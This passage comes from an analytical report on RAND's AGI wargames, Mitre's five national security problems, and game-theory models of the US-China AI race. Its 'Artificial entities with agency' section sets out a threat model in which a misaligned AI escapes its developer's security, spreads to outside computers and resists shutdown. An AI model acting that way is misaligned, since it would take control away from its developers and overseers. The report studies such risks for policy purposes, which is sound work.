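Players most wanted the government to have better biological surveillance and early warning. They also asked for ways to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons, and for more intelligence and counterintelligence, which would help keep spies and thieves away from dangerous research.

RAND's summary of the ten runs doesn't give the players' reasons for putting surveillance first, but the scenario suggests several. The most obvious is that an outbreak is easier to contain when it is found early. If the number of infections doubles every four days, a government that discovers the outbreak 12 days earlier has an eighth as many cases to deal with. It may be able to trace contacts and isolate people instead of closing schools and businesses. Early samples could also help investigators find the source before the virus has spread through many hosts and places.

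Disease surveillance is also useful however the four disputes are resolved. It can detect an outbreak whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer, and whether the virus came from a terrorist or a lab accident. It would help with natural diseases too. Players who disagreed about almost everything else could therefore agree on it, and none of them had to pay for it out of a real budget. Surveillance would be useful even if the scenario were unlikely, though a pandemic scenario does make it look valuable.

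The automated summary indicates that players thought AI was impossible to contain. If so, that would be another reason for surveillance, because a government that doubts it can prevent a disaster has to notice one quickly and limit the harm. According to the same summary, players also consistently favoured more medical countermeasures and partnerships between government and business. Without these, the government might detect a disaster early through surveillance but couldn't do much about it.

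A test for a known disease could miss a virus that nobody has seen before. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) models three methods that don't require knowing what to look for. Syndromic surveillance looks for unusual patterns of symptoms among patients. Wearable sensors can pick up changes in the body, perhaps before the wearer sees a doctor. Environmental sampling looks for traces of disease in people's surroundings, such as sewage or air.

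Environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest in the model, followed by wearable sensors, but both lost their advantage with highly transmissible pathogens. This is probably because a fast-spreading disease soon fills clinics with patients, so doctors notice it almost as quickly. A virus that causes a global pandemic, as in Viral Uplift, is likely to spread easily, so the most sophisticated detection system could gain the least time in the kind of crisis that made players want it. It might still be worth buying for slower diseases, or if a few days were enough to keep a virus out of most cities.

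Better data might help as much as new sensors. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense notes that information about human, animal and plant health is held in fragmented systems, and that AI could flag unusual patterns across them. The Belfer Center calls current outbreak detection "too reactive". But an alert saves time only if officials trust it enough to act, and after several false alarms they might well hesitate over a real one. A playbook could set out in advance which signals justify more testing and which justify closing an airport.

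### Economic disruption without an attacker

RAND held the 26 runs of its Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society scenarios between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. Shenk, Girven and colleagues conclude that the disruption AGI causes "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". They describe a period in which economic stability, technical control and social legitimacy (roughly, people's willingness to accept institutions and their rules as fair) might all collapse. They are concerned about job losses, and also that AGI could concentrate power.

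Players had good reason to doubt the main policy tools, though two-hour discussions are weak support for a claim about "every tool." Unemployment benefits last no longer than 26 weeks in most US states, which helps someone between similar jobs much more than someone whose whole occupation has disappeared. Retraining often takes longer than that, and workers have to guess which occupations AI won't disrupt. The central bank can cut interest rates to encourage spending, but companies might meet the extra demand with more AI instead of more staff.

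The players' warnings depend heavily on how fast AI replaces workers, which the exercises couldn't measure. A country can absorb a large change over 30 years because many workers retire and young people choose other careers. The same change over three years would leave people with mortgages and specialised skills no time to adjust.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models a range of economic outcomes from 2026 to 2030. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity but forces workers to look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030 and adds less than half a point to economic growth. The government could easily handle that with its existing tools.

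In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, yet the economy is growing by 15 percent a year. Workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so national income would have to grow by a third to keep their total pay the same. That would take just over two years at 15 percent growth. But the pay would go to fewer people, and the owners of AI and other capital would receive most of the gains.

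The problem in this collapse would be getting money from a booming part of the economy to people who had lost their place in it, not the country becoming poorer, so the players' worries about power and legitimacy make a lot of sense. The US government raises most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, which depend heavily on wages. To help people who had lost their jobs, it might need to tax profits more, just as the companies making those profits had become more powerful.

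Korinek and colleagues also surveyed US adults. Views varied widely, but the median answers matched the middle scenario, in which the economy grows by 8 percent by 2030 and cognitive employment falls by 4 percent. Players in nearly every RAND run warned of outcomes closer to the extreme scenario. They may have understood AI better than the average respondent, or the simulated crisis may have made them more pessimistic. Either way, a government would be wise to prepare for more than one level of disruption.

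In a military crisis, the president can move ships or put forces on alert fairly quickly. In an economic crisis, Congress decides on taxes and most benefits, and the states run unemployment insurance. A programme that pays people automatically when unemployment rises would avoid some delay, but Congress would have to pass it before the crisis, when voters might see little need for it.

### Business and civil society as players

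Players in the Business and Civil Society scenario act as business and civic leaders, so they can't deploy armed forces or pass laws. RAND's separate report on this scenario probably shares many runs with the November synthesis. The synthesis covers the same scenario and goes back to April 2025, a year before Society Speaks described the separate report. RAND doesn't state how many runs the two share, so adding the earlier report's runs to the 26 could count some players twice. The reports also can't serve as independent confirmation of each other.

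*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) gives the fullest account of what such players might do. It draws on five RAND exercises, a literature review, and interviews with people working in business and civil society, so its recommendations aren't simply what players asked for. The five exercises may also overlap with the others.

They start from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time. Private companies do most of the advanced research, technology moves faster than regulation, and many of the effects appear in places the state doesn't directly control. They therefore look for steps that people outside government could take under existing laws and market conditions, and separate a basic minimum of steps from those that need more coordination.

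| Who would act | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Leading AI developers, cloud providers and companies with high-risk uses | Keep a separate team for AI risk, set formal routes for raising concerns, and write safety cases |
| Smaller companies that use AI | Put a named executive in charge, list their uses of AI, sort them by risk, and let people override important decisions |
| Large buyers, investors, insurers and industry groups | Make safety a condition in purchasing and investment decisions, and spread common standards |
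| Employers, unions, philanthropies and community groups | Plan for job changes, retrain workers, strengthen local resilience, and give the public credible information |

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company can prepare one before a crisis and show it to an insurer or a customer.

The business and civil society work differs most clearly from the security exercises in how it treats companies. Players on the Principals Committee mostly wanted companies to help the government, for instance by switching off dangerous machines or sharing what they knew about their networks. Cibralic and colleagues describe AI companies as closest to where the risks begin, and so responsible for managing them from the start. Security players also worried mainly about who had attacked and whether to retaliate, while the business and civil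 society work focuses more on who is accountable inside an organisation, what customers and investors reward, and whether the public trusts what it hears.

RAND built part of this difference into the exercises. Its report on Robot Insurgency describes the Principals Committee scenarios as acute crises for US "national or economic security", and the players' job was to advise a president. People acting as business leaders would naturally look for things a business could do. RAND could test how much the players' own backgrounds mattered by giving the same economic crisis to security officials and to business leaders, with both groups playing the same roles.

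Some of the proposed steps would be cheap and useful even if AGI never arrived. For example, a company needs to know where it uses AI to respond well to a fault in one of its systems, and making a list costs little. Purchasing rules could also be powerful, because an AI developer that ignored a regulator's advice might still listen to its largest customers. But market pressure is much weaker against the biggest dangers. An insurer can charge a careless company more to cover ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so the premium wouldn't reflect the full harm.

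Retraining has a similar weakness, because employers have good reason to train workers they want to keep but much less reason to train them for jobs at another company. Unions and philanthropies would care more about those workers, but they don't have the money to support whole occupations for years. In the kind of disruption the players feared, most of the money would have to come from government. These groups could still find out early which towns and trades were in trouble, and people may trust a familiar local organisation more than a federal agency.

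## The five national security problems RAND identified

In February 2025, eight months before RAND published its first after-action report, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper that sorted the dangers of AGI into five national security problems: wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, nonexperts who can develop weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability. Mitre's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee the following month, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), summarizes the argument.

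Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. The announcement could raise all five problems at once. The model could search an enemy's networks for flaws, or rewrite an entire military's software. It could help an amateur write malware, or keep working after someone told it to stop. China might hear about the model and decide it had to act first.

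### Where the list came from

Mitre told the subcommittee that "our work has revealed" the five problems, but his testimony doesn't describe that work or mention any exercises. RAND had been running exercises since 2024, so players may well have influenced the list. But RAND first ran Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 and the economic scenarios in April 2025, too late to contribute to a February paper. If there was any influence between the list and those scenarios, the list probably influenced the scenarios.

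At least two of the problems also have sources outside RAND. For systemic shifts, Mitre cites Michael Horowitz's 2010 book on military innovation, and for loss of control, 2023 Senate testimony by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) warns of a similar set of dangers, including a ruptured balance of power and AI that gives rogue actors the skills of hackers and virologists.

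So the list is best read as a classification by experts, perhaps refined by what they heard in early exercises, rather than a result of the exercises. This limits what the later reports can add. If RAND writes a scenario in which AI agents escape control and the players worry about loss of control, their worry doesn't confirm that the problem belongs among the five.

### Wonder weapons

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a system that finds and exploits flaws in an enemy's cyber defences so well that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy can't retaliate with a cyberattack. The system would have to find flaws in everything the enemy could use to retaliate, get in without alerting anyone, and disable it all at about the same time. Unlike with an ordinary improvement in weapons, the enemy would have no chance to adapt. Mitre thinks such a weapon could upset the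 military balance in important regions, speed up the race, and create a risk that others would acquire it.

Such a strike would have to be almost perfect. If the enemy has 20 independent ways to retaliate and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all 20 is only about 36 percent. The odds would be better if many of the targets used the same flawed software, but the attacker couldn't test this on the real targets beforehand. The enemy might also respond with missiles or aircraft, which Mitre's example doesn't cover.

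In a June 2025 talk, Mitre said that no wonder weapon existed yet, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary by SMA, the Pentagon analysis programme that hosted him. He suggested that one might also be a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out.

Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, doubts that a sudden superweapon is likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects very advanced AI to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", and faster in some fields than in others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for intelligence alone to master. Even a real discovery may need years of validation and manufacturing before it gives a country any advantage.

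This is a good argument against most imagined wonder weapons, but it is weaker against Mitre's cyber example, because software doesn't need a factory and an attacker could use a newly discovered flaw the same day. Cyber operations seem like one of the more likely places for a wonder weapon to appear suddenly.

### Systemic shifts in power

AGI could also change the balance of power more slowly, as countries put it to use. Militaries would have to adapt their equipment, training and organisation, and some would do this better than others. Mitre says AGI might change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether precise weapons beat large numbers of weapons, and whether central or decentralised command works better. For example, a country that relies on hiding its mobile missile launchers would be much weaker if AI could reliably spot them in satellite images.

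Mitre cites Horowitz's claim that adopting a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan used carriers much more effectively in the Second World War. The claim supports treating systemic shifts as a serious problem. It also gives a reason to worry less about wonder weapons, since a country could invent AGI first and still lose to one that used it better.

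Sebastian Mallaby makes a similar argument about the economy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026). He suggests that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to use.

AGI might be an exception to the historical pattern because it could do some of the work of adoption itself, such as writing the new training manuals and redesigning the supply system. But it couldn't make an admiral give up a favourite ship or get Congress to close a base.

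A bigger weakness of this category is that it leaves open who would gain. AI that finds missile launchers would compete with AI that designs decoys, and if both sides had both, the balance might hardly change. Governments would find it difficult to prepare for a shift without knowing its direction, but they can still avoid relying too heavily on weapons that would become useless if, say, hiding became impossible.

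### Nonexperts with dangerous weapons

AGI might act as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor". A person who wants a weapon but lacks the training could ask it to explain each step and adapt the explanation to their situation. Unlike a published recipe, it could often explain why a beginner's last attempt failed. More people could then make dangerous weapons, including some whom nobody is watching.

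The main reason for doubt is that a lack of instructions may not be what stops most people from building a weapon of mass destruction. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build one is different from building it, and the laboratory trial with novices supports this distinction, at least for the AI models of mid-2025. But he argues that related technologies are making the practical work easier too, and that AI agents may do some of it themselves.

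That reply is strongest for malware, the example in his testimony, because an AI agent can write, test and correct a program without a laboratory or any physical skill. But malware often isn't a weapon of mass destruction, and it usually kills far fewer people than a successful biological weapon would. It is harder to establish that AI would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

### Artificial entities with agency

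Mitre also considers an AGI that becomes independent enough to count as an actor on the world stage. He imagines a system with advanced programming abilities that "breaks out of the box" and acts across cyberspace. It might be misaligned, meaning it operates in ways its designers or operators didn't intend. In the extreme case, its goals would give it a reason to resist being turned off, even without a survival instinct. Being switched off usually hinders progress towards almost any goal, so a system capable enough to notice this may try to prevent a shutdown.

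For this to happen, the system has to pursue a goal persistently, get past its developer's security, find computers elsewhere that can run it, and keep control of them despite their owners' efforts. Developers can try to stop it at each stage, but a system good enough at programming to get through one may well get through the others.

The result also may not be a single actor. Many copies with slightly different instructions might behave more like a spreading industrial accident than a hostile government. A government can try to negotiate with an actor or deter it, but it would mostly need to contain an accident and repair the damage.

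RAND's later work takes more account of smaller failures. A July 2026 RAND paper considers a world where damaging AI incidents keep happening, and argues that the value of AI will depend on how much benefit remains after losses from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. Mazarr likewise expects a growing number of separate dangers, some very serious, from malicious users and from AI that causes harm spontaneously.

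### Instability

The last problem is that countries and companies might cause a crisis by racing towards AGI, whether or not anyone achieves it. What governments believe a rival's AI can do could matter as much as what it can actually do, so a claim like the US company's in Two Moonshots could be dangerous even if it was exaggerated. Mitre compares this to the Cold War fear that a miscalculation would start a nuclear war.

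Mazarr doesn't think either country sees the competition this way so far. US officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most of the reports he has seen, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which applying and spreading AI matters as much as having the best model. He admits these views could change if a clear threshold appeared, because leaders would then have to consider the possibility of strategic defeat.

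A faster race could be safer if the most dangerous period is when nobody knows who is ahead, because speed would shorten that period. But this would only work if the race had a clear end, and leaders would have less time to correct a false report or set up a way to talk to each other. If one uncertain lead followed another, speed would make things worse.

### What a sprint to AGI would do

The five problems are most useful for finding trade-offs. Mitre told the senators that the problems could serve as a rubric for judging the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy. Progress on one problem may make others worse, according to SMA's summary of his June talk. For example, a US government-backed sprint to AGI, with public money, priority access to electricity and a deadline, could have good and bad effects on all five.

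| Problem | How a sprint might help | How it might hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | The United States might discover one first and learn how to defend against it | The weapon might exist sooner, and foreign spies could steal it |
| Systemic shifts | The armed forces and companies might get AGI earlier | Money and skilled people might move from adoption to research |
| Nonexperts | The government could limit who uses the most capable model | Developers would have less time to build safeguards |
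| Artificial entities | The government could require strict tests as a condition of funding | A deadline would put pressure on everyone to shorten the tests |
| Instability | A large lead might persuade rivals to stop racing | Rivals might sabotage the programme before the lead became permanent |

The entries in the table differ enormously in likelihood and importance, so counting them wouldn't settle whether a sprint is a good idea. Someone most worried about a Chinese wonder weapon could accept every drawback listed, while someone most worried about loss of control might reject the sprint even if it did well on everything else.

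Secrecy creates some of the sharpest conflicts between solutions to the five problems. A secret programme could keep a dangerous model away from amateurs and make it harder to steal. But it would also keep AGI from most of the people who would need to use it, and Chinese analysts who couldn't see the programme might assume the worst. An open programme would reverse most of these effects. The government could try to combine the benefits of both by publishing the programme's general purpose and safety rules while protecting the model itself, though China would have little reason to trust the published rules.

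The case for a sprint is strongest if the first country to reach AGI gets a decisive and permanent advantage, but China would then also have the strongest reason to stop the United States from finishing. Better management can't remove this problem. If AGI gives only a modest lead, a sprint is less provocative but also less necessary.

Mitre's own advice involves a milder version of this conflict. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre recommends that the government understand the current technology, experiment with national security uses of AI, and plan for contingencies such as loss of control or a Chinese technological surprise. The experiments would include looking for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". That is sensible if the aim is to recognise such a weapon early, but a Chinese official who learned of the search could easily conclude that the United States was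 trying to build one.

### How the scenarios match the problems

Most of the published scenarios have a fairly clear counterpart among the five problems, but none of them fits perfectly.

| Scenario | Closest problem | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Instability | Much of the discussion concerns how to work with a private company |
| Cyber Surprise | Wonder weapons | China's system is better than American defences but might not be decisive |
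| Robot Insurgency | Artificial entities | At first the attacker could equally be a state or a terrorist group |
| Viral Uplift | Nonexperts | The virus escapes by accident, and skilled people may have made it |
| European cyber crisis | Nonexperts | The criminals may already have had considerable skill |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | Systemic shifts, loosely | Mass unemployment and a loss of legitimacy can happen without any change in the balance of power |

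Some scenarios fit the five problems poorly, which is a strength of the exercises. Officials in a real crisis wouldn't know which problem they faced, and that uncertainty led to the players' hardest decisions in Robot Insurgency. A crisis can also involve several problems at once, as when the virus in Viral Uplift sets off an arms race.

A more serious problem is that the economic scenarios fit the list poorly. Mitre defines systemic shifts in terms of national power and measures them by comparing countries. If AI put a fifth of workers out of a job in both the United States and China, both would face a disaster even if neither gained on the other. RAND's report on the economic scenarios lists three things that might collapse (economic stability, technical control and social legitimacy), but only technical control has an obvious place among the five problems. The five also have no clear place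 for a company or president that uses AGI to escape democratic control at home.

Mitre and Predd set out to describe only national security problems, so this doesn't make their list wrong. But a policy could handle all five problems well and still leave the country in economic ruin. Officials who use the list to judge policies would need to add at least one more question, about how a policy affects people's livelihoods and their control over their own government.

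Systemic shifts are also hard to explore in a two-hour crisis. A military takes years to adopt a technology, and there may never be a week when the process looks like an emergency. RAND's format is much better suited to a sudden attack or announcement. If Horowitz is right about adoption, officials in the exercises could be spending the least time on the change that matters most for the balance of power.

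### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

RAND researchers have also studied the race with game theory, which uses mathematics to predict what players would do if each chose the best response to the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when the race to AGI has this structure.

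They imagine two countries that each choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B from using the technology later. If either country accelerates, each loses c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the country on the baseline path has a chance x, less than half, of finishing first. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.

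For example, suppose that A is 100, B is 20, c is 10 and x is 0.25. These numbers are invented and have no unit. If both countries choose the baseline path, each can expect half of 100 plus half of 20, which is 60. If one accelerates alone, it has a 75 percent chance of getting 100 and a 25 percent chance of getting 20, for an expected value of 80, or 70 after subtracting the cost c. The other country can expect 40 minus 10, or 30. If both accelerate, each can expect 60 minus 10, or 50.

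| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60 each | Country 1 gets 30, Country 2 gets 70 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | Country 1 gets 70, Country 2 gets 30 | 50 each |

Country 1 does better by accelerating whether its rival holds back (70 instead of 60) or accelerates (50 instead of 30). The same is true of Country 2. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back.

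The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is that (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost c. In the example, this gain is 0.25 times 80, or 20, which is more than the cost of 10.

If c were 30 instead, a country that accelerated alone would get only 50, so neither would want to be the first to abandon the baseline path. But mutual acceleration would also be stable, because a country that held back while its rival accelerated would get 10, rather than the 30 it would get by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Both countries prefer restraint, but each needs to be confident that the other will choose it.

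This result depends partly on the assumption that once one country has accelerated, the danger doesn't grow if the other joins in. If a second accelerating country instead raised the danger from 30 to 55, a country whose rival had accelerated would get 5 by joining the race and 10 by holding back, so it would do better to hold back. Abraham and colleagues recognise that changing this assumption could change the players' strategies.

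The example also shows why adoption matters. If the country that comes second could use AGI well enough to get 70 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 20 to 7.5. That is less than the cost of 10, so the race would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. So if Horowitz is right and both countries believe it, they should feel less pressure to race. Abraham and colleagues combine the benefits of developing and adopting AGI in A and B, but note that countries might pursue the two separately.

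They also consider a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until then. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round and the cost stays at 10. In each round without AGI, both countries earn 5 if they hold back and 4 if they both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 7. If both always hold back, the race is worth 105 to each country. Accelerating alone throughout is worth 133, so each country is tempted to cheat. But if its rival notices after one round and accelerates from then on, cheating is worth only about 91.

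Restraint can therefore last if countries can detect cheating quickly and respond to it, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification. Verification would be hardest to rely on in a crisis like Two Moonshots, where players think AGI may be only months away and retaliation in later rounds may come too late.

The model supports parts of Mitre and Predd's list but reduces it to two quantities. The difference between A and B covers the advantages that a wonder weapon or a systemic shift might bring. The cost c covers misuse by nonexperts, uncontrolled AGI and conflict between great powers. This makes the trade-off between speed and safety clear but hides conflicts among the risks combined in c. For example, a secret programme could keep an AI model from terrorists but alarm China.

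Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks and rewards in the same way. Their model can therefore show why two well-informed countries might race, but not how a false belief could start a war. Mitre's account of instability, by contrast, depends on governments misreading each other. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the possible changes for future work.

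### Sabotage, restraint and resilience

A country that fears losing could also try to slow its rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China with this option. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but if the game is played only once, the dominant outcome is for each country to sabotage the other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes competition and instability worse. However, when the model includes the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, the two countries may have reason to cooperate on stopping the spread of dangerous AI.

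In Root's account, the five problems affect each other. Wonder weapons make instability worse, but a shared fear of nonexperts and uncontrolled AI could reduce it. Root's result for repeated play differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, who found that repeated play could support restraint. The two results may be compatible, since the models give the countries different choices and repeated games often have many possible outcomes. But the difference does mean that the United States and China won't necessarily cooperate just because they have to keep dealing with each other.

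Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the peace by deterring states from aggressive bids for AI dominance. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, any state that makes such a bid can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They compare this with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

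Mazarr thinks this would make war more likely. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify an attack, and there is no obvious point at which to launch one. He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because deterrence then depended on each side knowing that a first strike wouldn't prevent retaliation, while the sabotage plan depends on a first strike succeeding.

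His objection about targets is strongest against physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider covert operations that damage a model during training, which might need to reach only a few computers. But secret sabotage is a poor public warning, and the victim might mistake it for a technical fault or blame the wrong country.

Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also recommends better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, including protecting data centers and preparing society to function during disruptions. He admits that the promises would be weak by themselves, but a government that could survive an attack would have less to fear if the other side broke its promise.

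The "AGI Rideout" strategy is broadly similar. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, even as those capabilities change quickly. They hope this will deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress.

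Rideout should do better than a sprint on wonder weapons and instability. If the United States could survive a Chinese breakthrough, China would gain less from making it, and American leaders would feel less need to prevent it by force. In the prisoner's dilemma, resilience brings B closer to A. Rideout would help less with systemic shifts, because a country can survive every attack and still lose influence to one that uses AI better. Whether it helped against nonexperts would depend on how far the protection extended beyond the AI industry and the armed forces, for example to hospitals that would have to treat patients infected with a new virus.

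Resilience also has trade-offs. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the country's AI infrastructure so that no enemy could destroy it all. But the cooperation that Abraham and colleagues describe depends on verification, and inspectors can't easily check hidden data centers. More sites could also give spies more places to steal a model. Some tools for countering a rival's AI in wartime might be just as useful for sabotaging it in peacetime, so China could see them as preparation for an attack. Hardening hospitals and power companies is a good place to start because it avoids most of these difficulties.

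### Other ways to divide up the problem

Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND organised a 2025 paper on US-China incentives around the five problems, but later RAND work often divides the subject differently. In their paper on common ground, Predd and colleagues reduce the requirements to two, human agency and a stable security system. Wonder weapons and instability mostly threaten the security system, while uncontrolled AI mostly threatens human agency. An economic collapse that leaves people with no say in what happens to them also mostly threatens human agency, so the two requirements cover the largest gap in the original list. However, they give officials less help in recognising a particular danger.

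The July 2026 RAND paper on AI incidents describes competition as five related races, including races to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI and to adopt AI throughout the economy. A country could win the race to develop AGI and lose the others. This is a useful correction to the idea of a single AI race, and it covers adoption more specifically than Mitre's broad category of systemic shifts does.

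In its August 2026 report on the superpowers, CNAS offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. This is closest to Mitre's concern with wonder weapons and systemic shifts. Because the framework focuses on the two countries' relative power, it is well suited to asking who benefits, which Mitre's testimony leaves open. It is less suited to dangers that could hurt both countries, such as a pandemic or an AI system that neither controls.

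By September 2026 RAND had published a broader strategy called "Freedom of Action". Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises its main idea in the newsletter *Import AI 473* as spending money now to keep options open, because nobody knows how the development of very advanced AI will go. The strategy includes work on AI safety, tools for checking possible international agreements, reform of national security institutions, and preparation for disruption in society, so it covers the economic and social damage that fits poorly among the five problems. RAND also recommends "break-glass" plans, which governments would write in advance and use only in an emergency.

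## What other players and other kinds of exercise found

Most of the players' findings so far come from Americans on one committee responding to a crisis that RAND wrote, so some may depend on who the players were or on the format. Exercises with other governments or different rules offer a rough check on this.

### Three European cabinets

The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France used RAND's format but simulated a European government instead of the US government. Between 45 and 60 senior officials played cabinet members, far more officials than in the four Robot Insurgency runs. The European exercises are therefore better evidence of what officials think their own governments lack. Shamir and colleagues also wanted to give the officials practical experience of AI risks, so the sessions were partly meant to teach.

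FlowGPT is a fictional advanced AI model made by a company that the government has publicly backed and funded. Criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, ministers can pressure the company. In the second, an equally capable "open-weight" model with few safeguards appears, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The government then loses most of its leverage, because criminals cut off from FlowGPT can switch to the new model.

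Officials first had to decide whether they were facing a national crisis or a routine problem for the police and cyber agencies. This took time they could have spent responding, and they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. American players in Robot Insurgency didn't have this difficulty, because their scenario opened with a deadly attack. The difference probably comes from the scenario rather than from the players being European. A committee in Washington might have the same difficulty if a crisis built up through hundreds of ordinary-looking attacks.

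The government's support for FlowGPT's developer made the decision harder. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a strategic asset. Officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks, so they relied on what the company chose to tell them. In Two Moonshots, the US company was still asking for support, and players discussed what to offer it. The European government had already backed FlowGPT's developer, which gave it its own reasons to believe the company's reassurances.

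This problem could arise in the United States too, but it is probably worse in a country with only one leading AI company. France has an obvious national champion, Mistral, while the US government could turn against one American developer and still have several others. Officials saw public funding and procurement as a way to get more information from developers. That would work best if the government set the conditions before it paid, since threatening to withdraw support later would also threaten its own investment.

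Several other European gaps match the American ones and don't depend on having a champion. The European officials wanted independent technical expertise, as players did in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. American players had also wanted more detail than the existing list of critical infrastructure sectors gave. Both groups wanted international arrangements ready before a crisis, because negotiating them during one took too long.

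The Europeans were more specific about public messages, and thought practical information for the people and organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad warning or silence. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat only with a few trusted allies or much more widely, including with potential adversaries. Proposals for protecting infrastructure included restricting access to FlowGPT and staging simulated attacks on critical systems. Given the second turn, the simulated attacks look like the better choice, because they would find weaknesses that criminals could exploit with any model.

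These matches make it less likely that the gaps are specific to Washington, but the format may have produced them, since the European exercises used it too. The European exercises also changed both the country and the scenario, so differences in the results could come from either. Finding out who was behind the attack dominated Robot Insurgency but wasn't among the main issues in the European exercises, most likely because officials there knew that criminals were using FlowGPT. RAND could separate the effects of country and scenario by running the FlowGPT scenario with American officials.

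### Rival teams in Intelligence Rising

Players in Intelligence Rising compete in teams to develop very advanced AI, rather than sitting on a single committee. There are usually four teams, two representing governments such as the United States and China and two representing AI companies. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

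Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its research effort. It commits to these choices before it knows what the other teams are doing, and it can keep its choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results using judgment, dice, and scores for each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

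In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024; published in the journal *Futures* in 2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues looked for patterns in 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Three facilitators separately listed what they had learned, and a colleague who hadn't facilitated then led them in grouping their answers.

When teams did their research openly, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. Company players told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own research. Teams also tended to split into national blocs. Players running China and a Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together at one table, though nobody had told them to.

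In quite a few Intelligence Rising games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Predd and colleagues had found that belief in a first-mover advantage made players recommend more aggressive responses. Players in Intelligence Rising could carry out such responses, and the team they attacked could retaliate.

The leader's advantage often didn't last, however. Several teams frequently reached radically transformative AI together in the final turn. The rules somewhat encourage these close finishes, because a facilitator can introduce a breakthrough that several teams then use. Theft of AI models or research secrets was also one of the most common events, and it sometimes surprised teams that had been doing well. The thefts suggest that a committee estimating how long a lead will last should also ask how well the leading company protects its models.

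Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and they often broke the agreements they made. The facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had worked on verification. Usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated. This fits Abraham and colleagues' argument that restraint depends on detecting cheating quickly.

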